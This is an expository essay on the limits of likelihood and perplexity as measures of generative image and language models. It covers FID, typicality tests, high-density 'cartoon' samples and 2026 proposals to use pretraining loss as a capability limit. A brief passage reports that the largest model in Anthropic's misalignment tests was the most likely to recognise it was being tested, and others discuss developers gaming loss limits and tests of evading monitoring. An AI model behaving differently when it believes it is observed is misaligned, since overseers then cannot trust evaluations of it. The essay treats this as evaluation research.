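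DiT-XL/2 has the second-worst FID of the five but the best score on both distances. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, has about the same FID as DiT-XL/2 but does far worse on the other two scores. Training on the measure itself can make the problem worse. Including the Fréchet distance on Inception features in JiT-H's training improved its FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but worsened its fidelity distance from 56.58 to 61.71. By extrapolation from smaller sets, 100,000 real photographs would have an FID of about 0.4, roughly the same as the generator's. The same treatment improved another generator on every score, so the effect varies by model.

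Like FID, the Chamfer distance scores stored photographs well, because its fidelity half is a nearest-neighbour lookup that counts closeness as success. Vashist and colleagues support the measure mainly by showing that it responds to known kinds of damage and agrees with accepted views, such as the belief that GANs leave out part of the data.

The comparisons of trained networks above rely on FID and similar scores, or on the researchers' own impressions of the samples. Human ratings would be better evidence of sample quality. Vashist and colleagues cite earlier work which found that Inception features, which are used by FID, match human judgments of image quality poorly. The human study that Theis and colleagues cite compares people's judgments with likelihood, but only for small image patches and a single training objective.

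Nobody has scored the models in the likelihood tables with the Chamfer distance, so we have to judge partly from the size of the FID gaps how much of the divergence between likelihood and sample quality would remain. The reversals that Vashist and colleagues report are mostly between models whose FIDs differ by about 1 or less, and several of the finer comparisons above depend on gaps that small. The rise in FID from 4.79 to 4.98 after averaging is weak evidence that averaging harms images, though it is still fair evidence that a lower loss didn't help much. The difference between the combined EDM and VDM model's FID of 2.01 and EDM's 2.02 is meaningless.

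The larger FID gaps are harder to attribute to the measure itself. FIDs of 65.93, 13.51 and 3.17 on the same dataset are much further apart than those in the reversals. The Inception score also ranks the two diffusion models in the same order as FID, though it relies on the same network and so is not an independent check. In the Real NVP comparison, the network with the worse likelihood produced the more coherent faces, a judgment that did not rely on FID.

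Part of the divergence between likelihood and sample quality can be shown without measuring quality. If VDM takes over from EDM once the noise is down to half a brightness level, every step before the switch is the same as with EDM alone. The finished images can therefore typically differ by only about half a level per value, which no viewer could see. A score meant to track visible quality should be equal for both models, but their log-likelihoods differ by 0.38 bits per dimension, or about 800 nats per image.

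## Why the likelihood of a single image does not measure its realism

The likelihoods compared so far are averages over many held-out images, and they are used to score models. A model that can compute likelihoods can also do so for a single image, and people often use the result to score that image. As Theis notes, researchers who search for anomalies usually define them as items with a low probability under a model of normal data. Others push synthetic images towards higher density to make them more realistic.

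The theorem that the true distribution scores best on average is about comparing models on the same images, not comparing one image with another. Even under the true distribution, some real photographs would have much higher likelihoods than others. A photograph of a clear sky compresses to a shorter file than one of a gravel path, so it has a higher likelihood, but both are equally realistic.

### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

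Take a Gaussian with $d=3{,}072$ dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. Its log-density is

$$\log q(x)=-\frac d2\log(2\pi)-\frac12\|x\|^2,$$

which is highest at the centre, where $\|x\|=0$. In a random sample each squared coordinate is 1 on average, so $\|x\|^2$ is about 3,072. The sample therefore lies about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ from the centre, and its log-density is about 1,536 nats below the maximum. The distance varies between samples by only about 0.7, and the probability that a sample falls within half the usual distance is below $10^{-424}$.

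Samples fall far from the centre because there is so little volume near it. A thin shell at the usual distance has $2^{3071}$ times the volume of an equally thin shell at half that distance, a difference of about 2,129 nats in log volume. The log density is only 1,152 nats lower in the outer shell, so a sample is far more likely to land there.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of samples from a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density of any image, but the samples never resemble it. Its log-likelihood would be 0.72 bits per dimension higher than a typical sample's, about ten times the gap between van den Oord's best autoregressive network of 2016 and the runner-up.

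The typical set of a distribution contains the items whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy $H$:

$$\big|-\log q(x)-H\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

For the Gaussian, this reduces to $\tfrac12\big|\,d-\|x\|^2\big|\le\varepsilon$, which is a thin shell around the centre. The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so a band of 120 nats on either side of the average contains nearly all samples. The log-density at the centre is more than 1,400 nats above the top of that band.

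Density is also a flawed score for a single item because it depends on how the data are represented. Theis gives the example of an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero. If we write the same quantity as $y=e^{-x}$, the density becomes flat, so every value scores the same. Comparing two models' densities for the same item avoids this problem, because changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

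### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

An old proposal for making image classifiers safer is to train a generative model on the same images and refuse any input whose density under that model is too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, an invertible generator with an exact likelihood, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. It scored 3.464 bits per dimension on held-out CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the house numbers were more likely by about 2,300 nats per image on average, although a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like them.

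The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. An autoregressive model and a VAE gave the same result. The effect also appeared with other pairs of datasets. A Glow trained on clothing images scored 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits, where a lower score means a higher likelihood. But the effect went in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

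For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the difference by the mean and variance of the two sets of images. A Gaussian model shows how this works. If the model matches its training data exactly, a second dataset with the same mean but half the variance lies closer to the centre, and its average log-likelihood is higher by a quarter of a nat per dimension, or 768 nats over 3,072 dimensions. If the model is fitted to the narrower dataset instead, the wider data lie farther from the centre, and their average log-likelihood is 1,536 nats lower than that of the narrower data.

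This does not contradict the theorem about averages, which would be violated only if a wrong model scored higher than the true distribution on the same data. Here one model scores two datasets, and the simpler dataset gets the higher score.

### Cartoons from a model trained on photographs

The house numbers came from outside the model's training data, so that result does not settle whether likelihood is useful for ranking a model's own samples. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) examined the images to which diffusion models give the highest likelihoods. Other researchers had suggested that some diffusion models succeed because they avoid low-density samples, and Karczewski and colleagues asked what would happen if one aimed for the highest densities.

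Their high-density sampler works in two stages:

1. Start from pure noise and generate as usual until the image reaches a chosen noise level.
2. From then on, keep the model's usual update but leave out the random noise that the sampler normally adds at each step.

The sampler's image approximates the most probable finished image, given the noisy one at the switch. It is exact only when the data are Gaussian. For other data, an exact method would need at least 6,000 times as much computation per step on CIFAR-10. The approximation still works well in practice. In tests by Karczewski and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the sampler's image was more probable, given the same noisy starting image, than any of 512 ordinary completions at every noise level they tried.

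The look of the images depends on when the sampler switches. Switching while the noise is still heavy gives blank images, switching at moderate noise gives cartoon-like drawings with flat colours and little texture, and switching late gives blurry photographs. The models had learned from photographs of faces, churches and ImageNet objects, with no cartoons in the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also produced cartoon-like and blurry images with this sampler.

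The table shows average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. For each model it gives the sampler setting that reached the highest likelihood. (Scores can fall below zero because these are densities.)

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.23 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
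| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

For the faces, the gap of about 5 bits per dimension amounts to nearly a million bits per image. Ordinary sampling practically never reaches these images, for the same reason that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian practically never land near its centre.

Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 face photographs at six strengths and measured the likelihood of each version. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They compared the likelihoods with the size of each image as a PNG file, which is a rough measure of how much information the image holds. Across all 1,344 images the correlation was 97%, with smaller files having higher likelihoods. Six sevenths of those images were blurred, so much of the correlation comes from the wide range of blur. It could well be weaker among untouched photographs.

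One explanation is that an image's likelihood reflects how many ways the image can vary locally. A picture of grass can change in thousands of small ways and still be a picture of grass, so the model has to spread its probability over all of them. A flat patch of colour has few such variations, so the model concentrates its probability in a small region, where the density is high. A real photograph of grass can therefore have a lower likelihood than a cartoon.

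### Likelihood as a filter

A developer might use likelihood to discard a model's worst images before showing the rest. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, tested this with 12,000 images from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They kept the 10,000 most likely images and compared them with 10,000 random ones and with the results of other filters. Precision and recall are percentages here, and higher is better for both.

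| Selection rule | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 58.90 | 70.68 |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | 58.23 | 70.45 |
| Lowest generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.26 | 69.60 |
| Highest realism score | 9.76 | 67.95 | 66.32 |
| Lowest rarity score | 10.09 | 64.99 | 67.73 |

Choosing images by likelihood gave a worse FID than choosing them at random. The difference of 0.55 is small but several times the variation between repeated runs (a standard deviation of 0.07 for random selection). Precision and recall were about equal for the two methods. The 25 most likely images mostly had simple subjects on clean backgrounds, and some were not good pictures.

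To compute their own measure, generative uncertainty, Jazbec and colleagues slightly vary the weights in the model's last layer, generate an image from the same starting noise with each version, and measure how much the images' CLIP features differ. An image that changes a lot is probably a poor one. When they compared pixels instead, the measure became overly sensitive to backgrounds, much as likelihood is. This suggests that comparing pixels is part of the problem.

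Realism and rarity scores measure how far a sample lies from real images in Inception's feature space. FID uses Inception features too, so the comparison favours these scores somewhat. Filtering with them also removed the most variety, as the recall column shows. The experiment used one model to test likelihood and discarded only a sixth of the images, so it can't show that likelihood is always useless as a filter, but it gives no reason to filter with it.

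### Testing for typicality

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test that rejects batches of images whose likelihoods are either too high or too low. It computes a batch's average negative log-likelihood and compares it with the average over the training images, which estimates the model's entropy. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, they make the same comparison for many random batches of the same size drawn from held-out images. The test needs only likelihoods, so it works with any model that can compute them.

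The test solves the original puzzle fairly well. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten such images, but only about 1% of batches of real CIFAR-10 images. It would also reject the grey image in the Gaussian example and should reject most of the cartoons, since their likelihoods are far above those of ordinary samples.

The test fails when two kinds of image have similar likelihoods. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same distribution as those of the faces. The average for CIFAR-10 was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting the faces. An autoregressive model trained on images of clothing had the same problem with pictures of letters, and the test flagged only 1% of batches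 of 25 letters. Other kinds of model separated these pairs better, so the test's success depends on the model as well as the images.

Theis shows that the weakness is fundamental. Every sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a probability of exactly $2^{-10}$, so every sequence is typical, including ten heads in a row. Similarly, the Gaussian's density depends only on the distance from its centre. If we centre any photograph's values on zero and adjust the contrast until that distance is 55, the photograph becomes typical of a distribution that produces only noise.

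Typicality is therefore necessary for realism, with overwhelming probability, but far from sufficient. According to Theis, both typicality and high probability fail as tests of realism because they describe an image on the assumption that it came from the distribution, when the aim is to find out whether it did.

### Realism as randomness deficiency

Theis proposes a different measure, which compares the true distribution with other explanations of the image. Let $p$ be the true distribution. The randomness deficiency of an image $x$ is

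$$U(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-K(x),$$

where $K(x)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. The term $-\log_2 p(x)$ is the length of the file that a compression program built on $p$ would produce. If some short program describes the image in far fewer bits than that, the image probably did not come from $p$. Low values of $U$ mean that it is realistic.

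For example, 1,000 tosses of a fair coin take 1,000 bits to store under the true distribution, whatever the outcome. If all of them are heads, a program that prints "heads" 1,000 times might need 100 bits, so the deficiency is about 900. An alternating sequence of heads and tails also has a short program, and therefore a large deficiency. Ordinary random sequences have no such short program. In general, the probability that a sample from the true distribution has a deficiency of $k$ bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$, which is less than one in a million for 20 bits.

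One can write the same quantity as a contest between models. Every distribution that a program can compute gets a number $n$ and a weight $\pi_n$, and mixing them all gives

$$S(x)=\sum_n \pi_n\,Q_n(x),\qquad U(x)=\log_2 S(x)-\log_2 p(x).$$

Up to a constant, $-U(x)$ is then the log probability that $p$ produced the image, given the image and these weights. Simple distributions should get large weights. A flat grey image has a high likelihood under any reasonable model of photographs, but the very simple rule "always output grey" gives it a far higher likelihood, so its deficiency $U(x)$ is large. White noise also has a large deficiency, because its distribution is simple too.

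Theis calls $U$ a universal critic. A GAN's critic has to keep learning as the generator changes, whereas $U$ depends only on $p$. Its average over the samples of a model $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_q}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_q[U(x)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

with the divergence in bits. This is the reversed divergence that Huszár recommended for realistic samples. The correction $\log_2(1/\pi_q)$ is the cost of describing $q$, so the critic is sure to expose a bad model whose description is short compared with its divergence from the data.

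A model $q$ that stores its training set takes many bits to describe, so a single image from it scores as realistic. Theis considers this correct, because a training photograph is a real photograph. Judging many images together makes the model easier to detect, because the bits needed to describe $q$ are spread over the batch. Storing 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at 3 bits per value takes about 460 million bits, and the divergence is about 9,200 bits per image, so the bound guarantees detection only for batches of more than about 50,000 images. Looking for repeats, as Arora and Zhang did, would expose such a model after a few hundred images.

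### Why nobody can compute the universal critic

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one existed, a slightly longer program could go through all possible files in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. This is a contradiction, because the longer program would still be far shorter than a billion bits, and no program that short can print a file with that complexity. Any compressor gives an upper limit on $K(x)$, but there may always be a shorter description that nobody has found.

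Ordinary compressors can still serve as crude substitutes. Theis reports that Serrà and colleagues subtracted an image's size under a lossless compressor such as PNG from its negative log-likelihood, and that the puzzle of the house numbers virtually disappeared. In published figures for CIFAR-10, Glow needs 3.46 bits per value and PNG needs 5.87, which gives a score of −2.41. House numbers need 2.39 bits under Glow, so their score would be the same only if PNG needed 4.80 bits for them. If they are simple enough for PNG to need less, their score is higher, which means they are less familiar to the model.

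Theis finds a similar comparison in a popular method for making three-dimensional models from text, which uses a diffusion model of ordinary images to guide the shape. Maximising the likelihood alone gives blurry scenes, much like the late-switching images of Karczewski and colleagues. The method works best with a very strong setting that, in effect, favours images that are more likely given the text than in general. Theis argues that it succeeds because this approximates a universal critic. Theis is interpreting other people's results rather than reporting an experiment, but the argument explains why maximising the density alone works badly.

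### A compression result that uses the critic

*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz, 2025) uses an uncomputable critic to prove results about lossy compression, where the reconstructed image should be close to the original and also look real. Earlier theory defined realism as a match between the distributions of reconstructions and originals. Under that definition, the smallest possible files require the sender and receiver to share many random bits, a need nobody had observed in practice.

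Hamdi and colleagues replace the match between distributions with a requirement on the reconstructions themselves. They define a critic as any score $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\sum_x p(x)\,2^{\delta(x)}\le1,$$

which prevents it from giving high scores to many genuine samples. One such critic looks at runs of heads in coin tosses. The longest run in 1,000 fair tosses is usually around ten, while sequences that people make up tend to have runs that are too short. The requirement is that under every computable critic, the average score of the reconstructions stays bounded as the data get longer.

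Hamdi and colleagues prove that a fixed code with no shared randomness can meet this requirement and still produce files as small as the earlier theory allows. They draw the list of possible reconstructions at random from the distribution of the originals, so every entry is a genuine sample. The universal critic then covers all the other critics, because no computable critic's score can exceed its score by more than a constant. Nobody can compute the universal critic's score, but only the critic would have to, not the compression program. Hamdi and colleagues compare this to proofs in cryptography that assume an attacker with unlimited computing power.

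The main theorem is for long sequences of independent symbols. The pixels in a photograph are not independent, although the argument extends to some other sources. The bound on the score may also differ for each critic. So the theorem does not guarantee that any actual image compressor's output will look real.

The result also holds for batches of reconstructions, as long as the batch size grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the data. A fixed code can only output entries from its list, like a generator that stores photographs, but the list is so long that repeats practically never occur. At one bit per value, a CIFAR-10 image would have $2^{3072}$ possible reconstructions, and the chance of a repeat among a million would be below $10^{-900}$. If the batch grows faster than the number of possible sequences, it effectively reveals the whole distribution to the critic. The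 earlier requirement then applies again, and shared randomness is useful again. For 3,072 values with 256 levels each, that would take more than $256^{3072}$ images.

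## Likelihood as a measure of language models

More than half of the bits in an image model's likelihood can encode detail that nobody can see. Text has no equivalent of sensor noise. Readers see every word, and although the choice between "big" and "large" rarely matters, a model has to get many things right that readers do care about to predict text well. People also use language models much as likelihood tests them, by supplying some text and asking for more. Theis and colleagues' mixture of a good model and static works well in that situation, because the supplied text makes clear which part of the mixture should continue it. Log-likelihood is therefore a better measure of ability for text than for images.

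### Perplexity and ability

A language model splits text into tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for every other token, and averages the negative natural logarithms. This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is its exponential:

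$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is 1.39 nats and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Lower loss should go with greater ability because the next token often depends on knowledge or reasoning. To predict what follows "17 × 24 =" on a page of worked sums, a model must have memorized the answer or be able to multiply. Raising the probability of the right answer from 10% to 90% lowers the loss on that token by 2.2 nats. If one token in a thousand is like this, the average loss falls by only 0.0022 nats, so a tiny improvement in loss can go with a large improvement in arithmetic. The same drop in loss could equally come from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

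Loss has tracked ability fairly well in practice. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, so none of them could have memorized it. A linear formula using only this loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Loss alone may account for less.

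In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Forecasters often predict the loss from the size of the training run and then predict benchmark scores from the loss, but the errors of the two steps compound.

### OpenAI's proposal for a shared yardstick

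Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the fullest recent case for loss as a measure of language models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A good compressor and a good predictor are the same thing, for both text and images. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from better compression, so developers should all track perplexity.

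OpenAI released figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. It scored 13 models on the same set of held-out code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the independent evaluator METR. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column shows the geometric average of the probabilities that each model gave to the correct tokens.

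| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

These small differences add up over a long text. Over 1,000 tokens of code, lowering the log-perplexity from 0.91 to 0.761 makes the real text about $10^{65}$ times more probable. Pachocki links a log-perplexity of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

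Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little held-out data, as OpenAI admits, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Newer models may also train on more code, which would improve their scores on code in particular. Ivanov's results make this less likely to be the full explanation, because the type of test text (code, web pages or a mixture of other material) made little difference among the open models.

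Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. 机器之心 explains that loss is attractive for this purpose because it covers many abilities in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do. It can also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several problems that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that nobody knows the entropy of computer code, just as nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so a loss of 0.732 might be close to the best possible or far from it.

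Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models both need 1,200 nats for the same document, but one divides it into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,400. The first has a loss of 0.8 nats per token and a perplexity of 2.23, while the second has a loss of 0.5 and a perplexity of 1.65, although both fit the document equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, much as bits per dimension puts images of different sizes on one scale, and Ivanov also corrected for the tokens in his comparison. The companies' published figures have no such correction and come from different test data, so the loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 does not mean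 that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761.

### What the loss of a base model leaves out

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text and produces a model called a base model. The later stages, called post-training, include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers, such as a program that passes its tests. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

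Kaplan replied to Pachocki in December 2026 with Anthropic's loss figures and argued against using loss alone as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the argument's central numbers, which use OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column gives scores that the research organisation Epoch AI calculated itself, taken from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

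| OpenAI model | Loss of its base model | Score on Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are about 13 to 15 points apart, a large difference on a scale where GPT-3.5 scores 119 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Epoch AI's figures agree with Anthropic's to within about three points, so the argument does not depend on Anthropic's private version of the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively, according to 机器之心.

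Loss and capability scores separate just as clearly over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, yet the score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 152. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 but raised the score by only about 7 points, though Epoch AI's estimates for those early models are very uncertain. The best score on the index also began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI notes that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning around that time. In 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but 机器之心 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the index. A given drop in loss therefore does not seem to correspond to a fixed gain in score.

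Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. A good base model can be expected to do at least certain things, but its loss doesn't show how much it will gain from further training.

Ivanov tried to measure how much later training adds. In the formula fitted to the 19 open models, scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed loss was about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate transfers directly, because developers who could no longer improve their base models would put more effort into everything else.

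The OpenAI figures suggest that later training can add much more than this over short periods. In the 11 months between the releases of GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), the score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 18 points with almost no change in loss. Ivanov's estimate is lower probably in part because it includes only reasoning models. It therefore misses the jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, which was a large part of the gain between GPT-4o and o3.

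These results do not confirm the 2015 argument about mixtures, although both separate likelihood from something people want. The mixture is a single distribution with an excellent likelihood and terrible samples, whereas these results come from two distributions. The loss of 0.904 belongs to a base model, and the score of 142.5 belongs to o1, which was trained further and gives different probabilities to the same text. Nobody has published o1's own likelihood on OpenAI's code, and it may well be worse than the base model's, because reinforcement learning rewards success instead of prediction. The gap arises because the developers measured the likelihood of the base model and not the finished one. Perplexity also misses the benefit of reasoning before answering. As overfeed.news reports, Pachocki notes that a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, does not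 reduce perplexity. The loss is based on one prediction at each position in somebody else's text, so the model cannot work anything out first.

### When a good score is unwelcome

Researchers normally want a low loss, so the usual worry is that a score makes a model look better than it is. Under a limit on how low the loss may go, a developer near the limit would instead want its loss to look high while its products stay just as capable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this would be easy. The developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or train on something other than next-token prediction, such as text diffusion. Customers do not choose products by their pretraining loss, so the developer loses almost nothing by making it worse, whereas making a finished model score badly on benchmarks means either selling a worse product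 or cheating openly.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to text that does occur. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler cases are harder to judge, and sometimes it may be unclear whether a developer is gaming the measure or has found a better way to train. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be useful if competent outsiders administered it, though less useful than other ways of slowing development. Davidmanheim suspects that a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures.

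Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to use smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. In Anthropic's automated tests of four recent Claude models, the smallest scored worst for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest scored best (2.67). 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, in part because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

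### Bad text at almost no cost

The 2015 mixture bound shows that log-likelihood is also weak evidence about the quality of the text a model itself writes, which the objections above don't address. If a model samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces gibberish the other 99%, its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per document lower than the good model's. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to 20.09. OpenAI's loss has fallen by about that much every 11 days since February 2026. Over 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel, the difference is below 0.00005 nats per token.

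A prompt mostly fixes this model's output, as half a photograph does for the mixture with static. If the gibberish consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the good model has a loss of about 3 nats per token on ordinary prose, a single sensible token in the prompt raises the weight on the good model from 1% to about 96%. The mixture would answer questions well, even though it would almost always write nonsense without a prompt.

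Small errors at every step are a more realistic problem for text, and a prompt doesn't fix them. Suppose that at each token a model has a 0.46% chance of making a mistake that ruins the rest of the answer. Only about 1% of its 1,000-token answers would be free of such mistakes, yet on real text the errors would raise its loss by about 0.0046 nats per token. Halving the error rate would raise the share of answers without such mistakes to 10% and lower the loss by about 0.0023, roughly the difference in loss between the base models of GPT-4o and o3. Real models recover from many of their mistakes, so loss affects the share of usable answers less sharply than this, but small differences in loss do matter more for long answers.

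### Scoring the samples with a second model

Likelihood has a further weakness for diffusion language models, which usually provide only a lower bound on it. Pynadath and colleagues argued that this bound is unreliable for ranking models built in different ways.

A common alternative is generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of a model's samples under a second language model, often GPT-2 Large. Low values mean that the second model assigns the samples high probability. The metric requires only samples from the first model, so it works for any text generator.

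Ordinary perplexity averages the model's log-probabilities over real text. Generative perplexity averages a reference model's log-probabilities over the model's own text, which is the surprise that Huszár described in 2015, with a second language model in place of human knowledge. If $q$ is the model and $r$ the reference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,r)=\underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log r(x)]}_{\text{generative perplexity, as a log}}-\underbrace{\left(-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(x)]\right)}_{\text{entropy of the model}}.$$

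Generative perplexity includes only the first term, so a model can improve its score by becoming less varied, even if this takes it further from the reference.

For example, suppose the reference gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The table compares a model that matches these probabilities, one that sharpens them by squaring each and rescaling, and one that always picks the most likely token. Programs that generate text usually offer this kind of sharpening as a setting, called lowering the temperature.

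| Model | Generative perplexity | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence from the reference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 3.36 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Sharpened | 2.57 | 1.19 | 0.18 |
| Always the likeliest token | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With each step down the table, the score improves and the divergence worsens. Two diffusion models can therefore differ in generative perplexity because they use different temperatures or different rules for the order in which they reveal tokens, which have little to do with how well the models learned.

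Repetition is the worst case. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence and then repeats it until the text is 1,000 tokens long. Under the reference model, the loss is 3 nats for each token of the first sentence, but it soon drops to perhaps 0.05 nats per token as the sentence repeats. The total is 109 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 1.1. Ordinary prose at 3 nats per token has a perplexity of about 20, so the repetitive text scores much better, for much the same reason that a blurred photograph has a higher likelihood than a sharp one.

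Adding a measure of variety helps, but the choice of measure matters. Measuring how evenly a text uses its vocabulary exposes the repeated sentence. It would miss a model that writes the same excellent essay every time, because each copy has normal variety. It would also miss a model that recites its training data, and any reference model is likely to assign that text high probability.

The better correction is to subtract the entropy of the whole model, as the formula requires. Researchers can estimate this entropy by scoring the model's samples with the model's own probabilities, which needs an exact likelihood. A lower bound on the likelihood makes each sample seem less probable than it is, so the entropy estimate is too high and the divergence estimate is too low. A model with a looser bound would therefore look closer to the reference than it is. The exact scoring that Turok and colleagues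 proposed for models with a fixed order avoids this problem, so the same calculation can correct both ordinary and generative perplexity.

Even the corrected score depends on the reference model. GPT-2 Large is weak by current standards and would assign a lower likelihood to a correct proof or an accurate report of recent news than to fluent platitudes. A model much better than its reference will always score worse than a perfect imitation of that reference.

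### Why rare events set a limit on every estimate

Both kinds of perplexity are averages over a finite number of texts, used to estimate a quantity that depends on all possible texts. No method can reliably estimate a KL divergence from samples without assuming something about the distributions, because events too rare to appear in the sample can determine its value.

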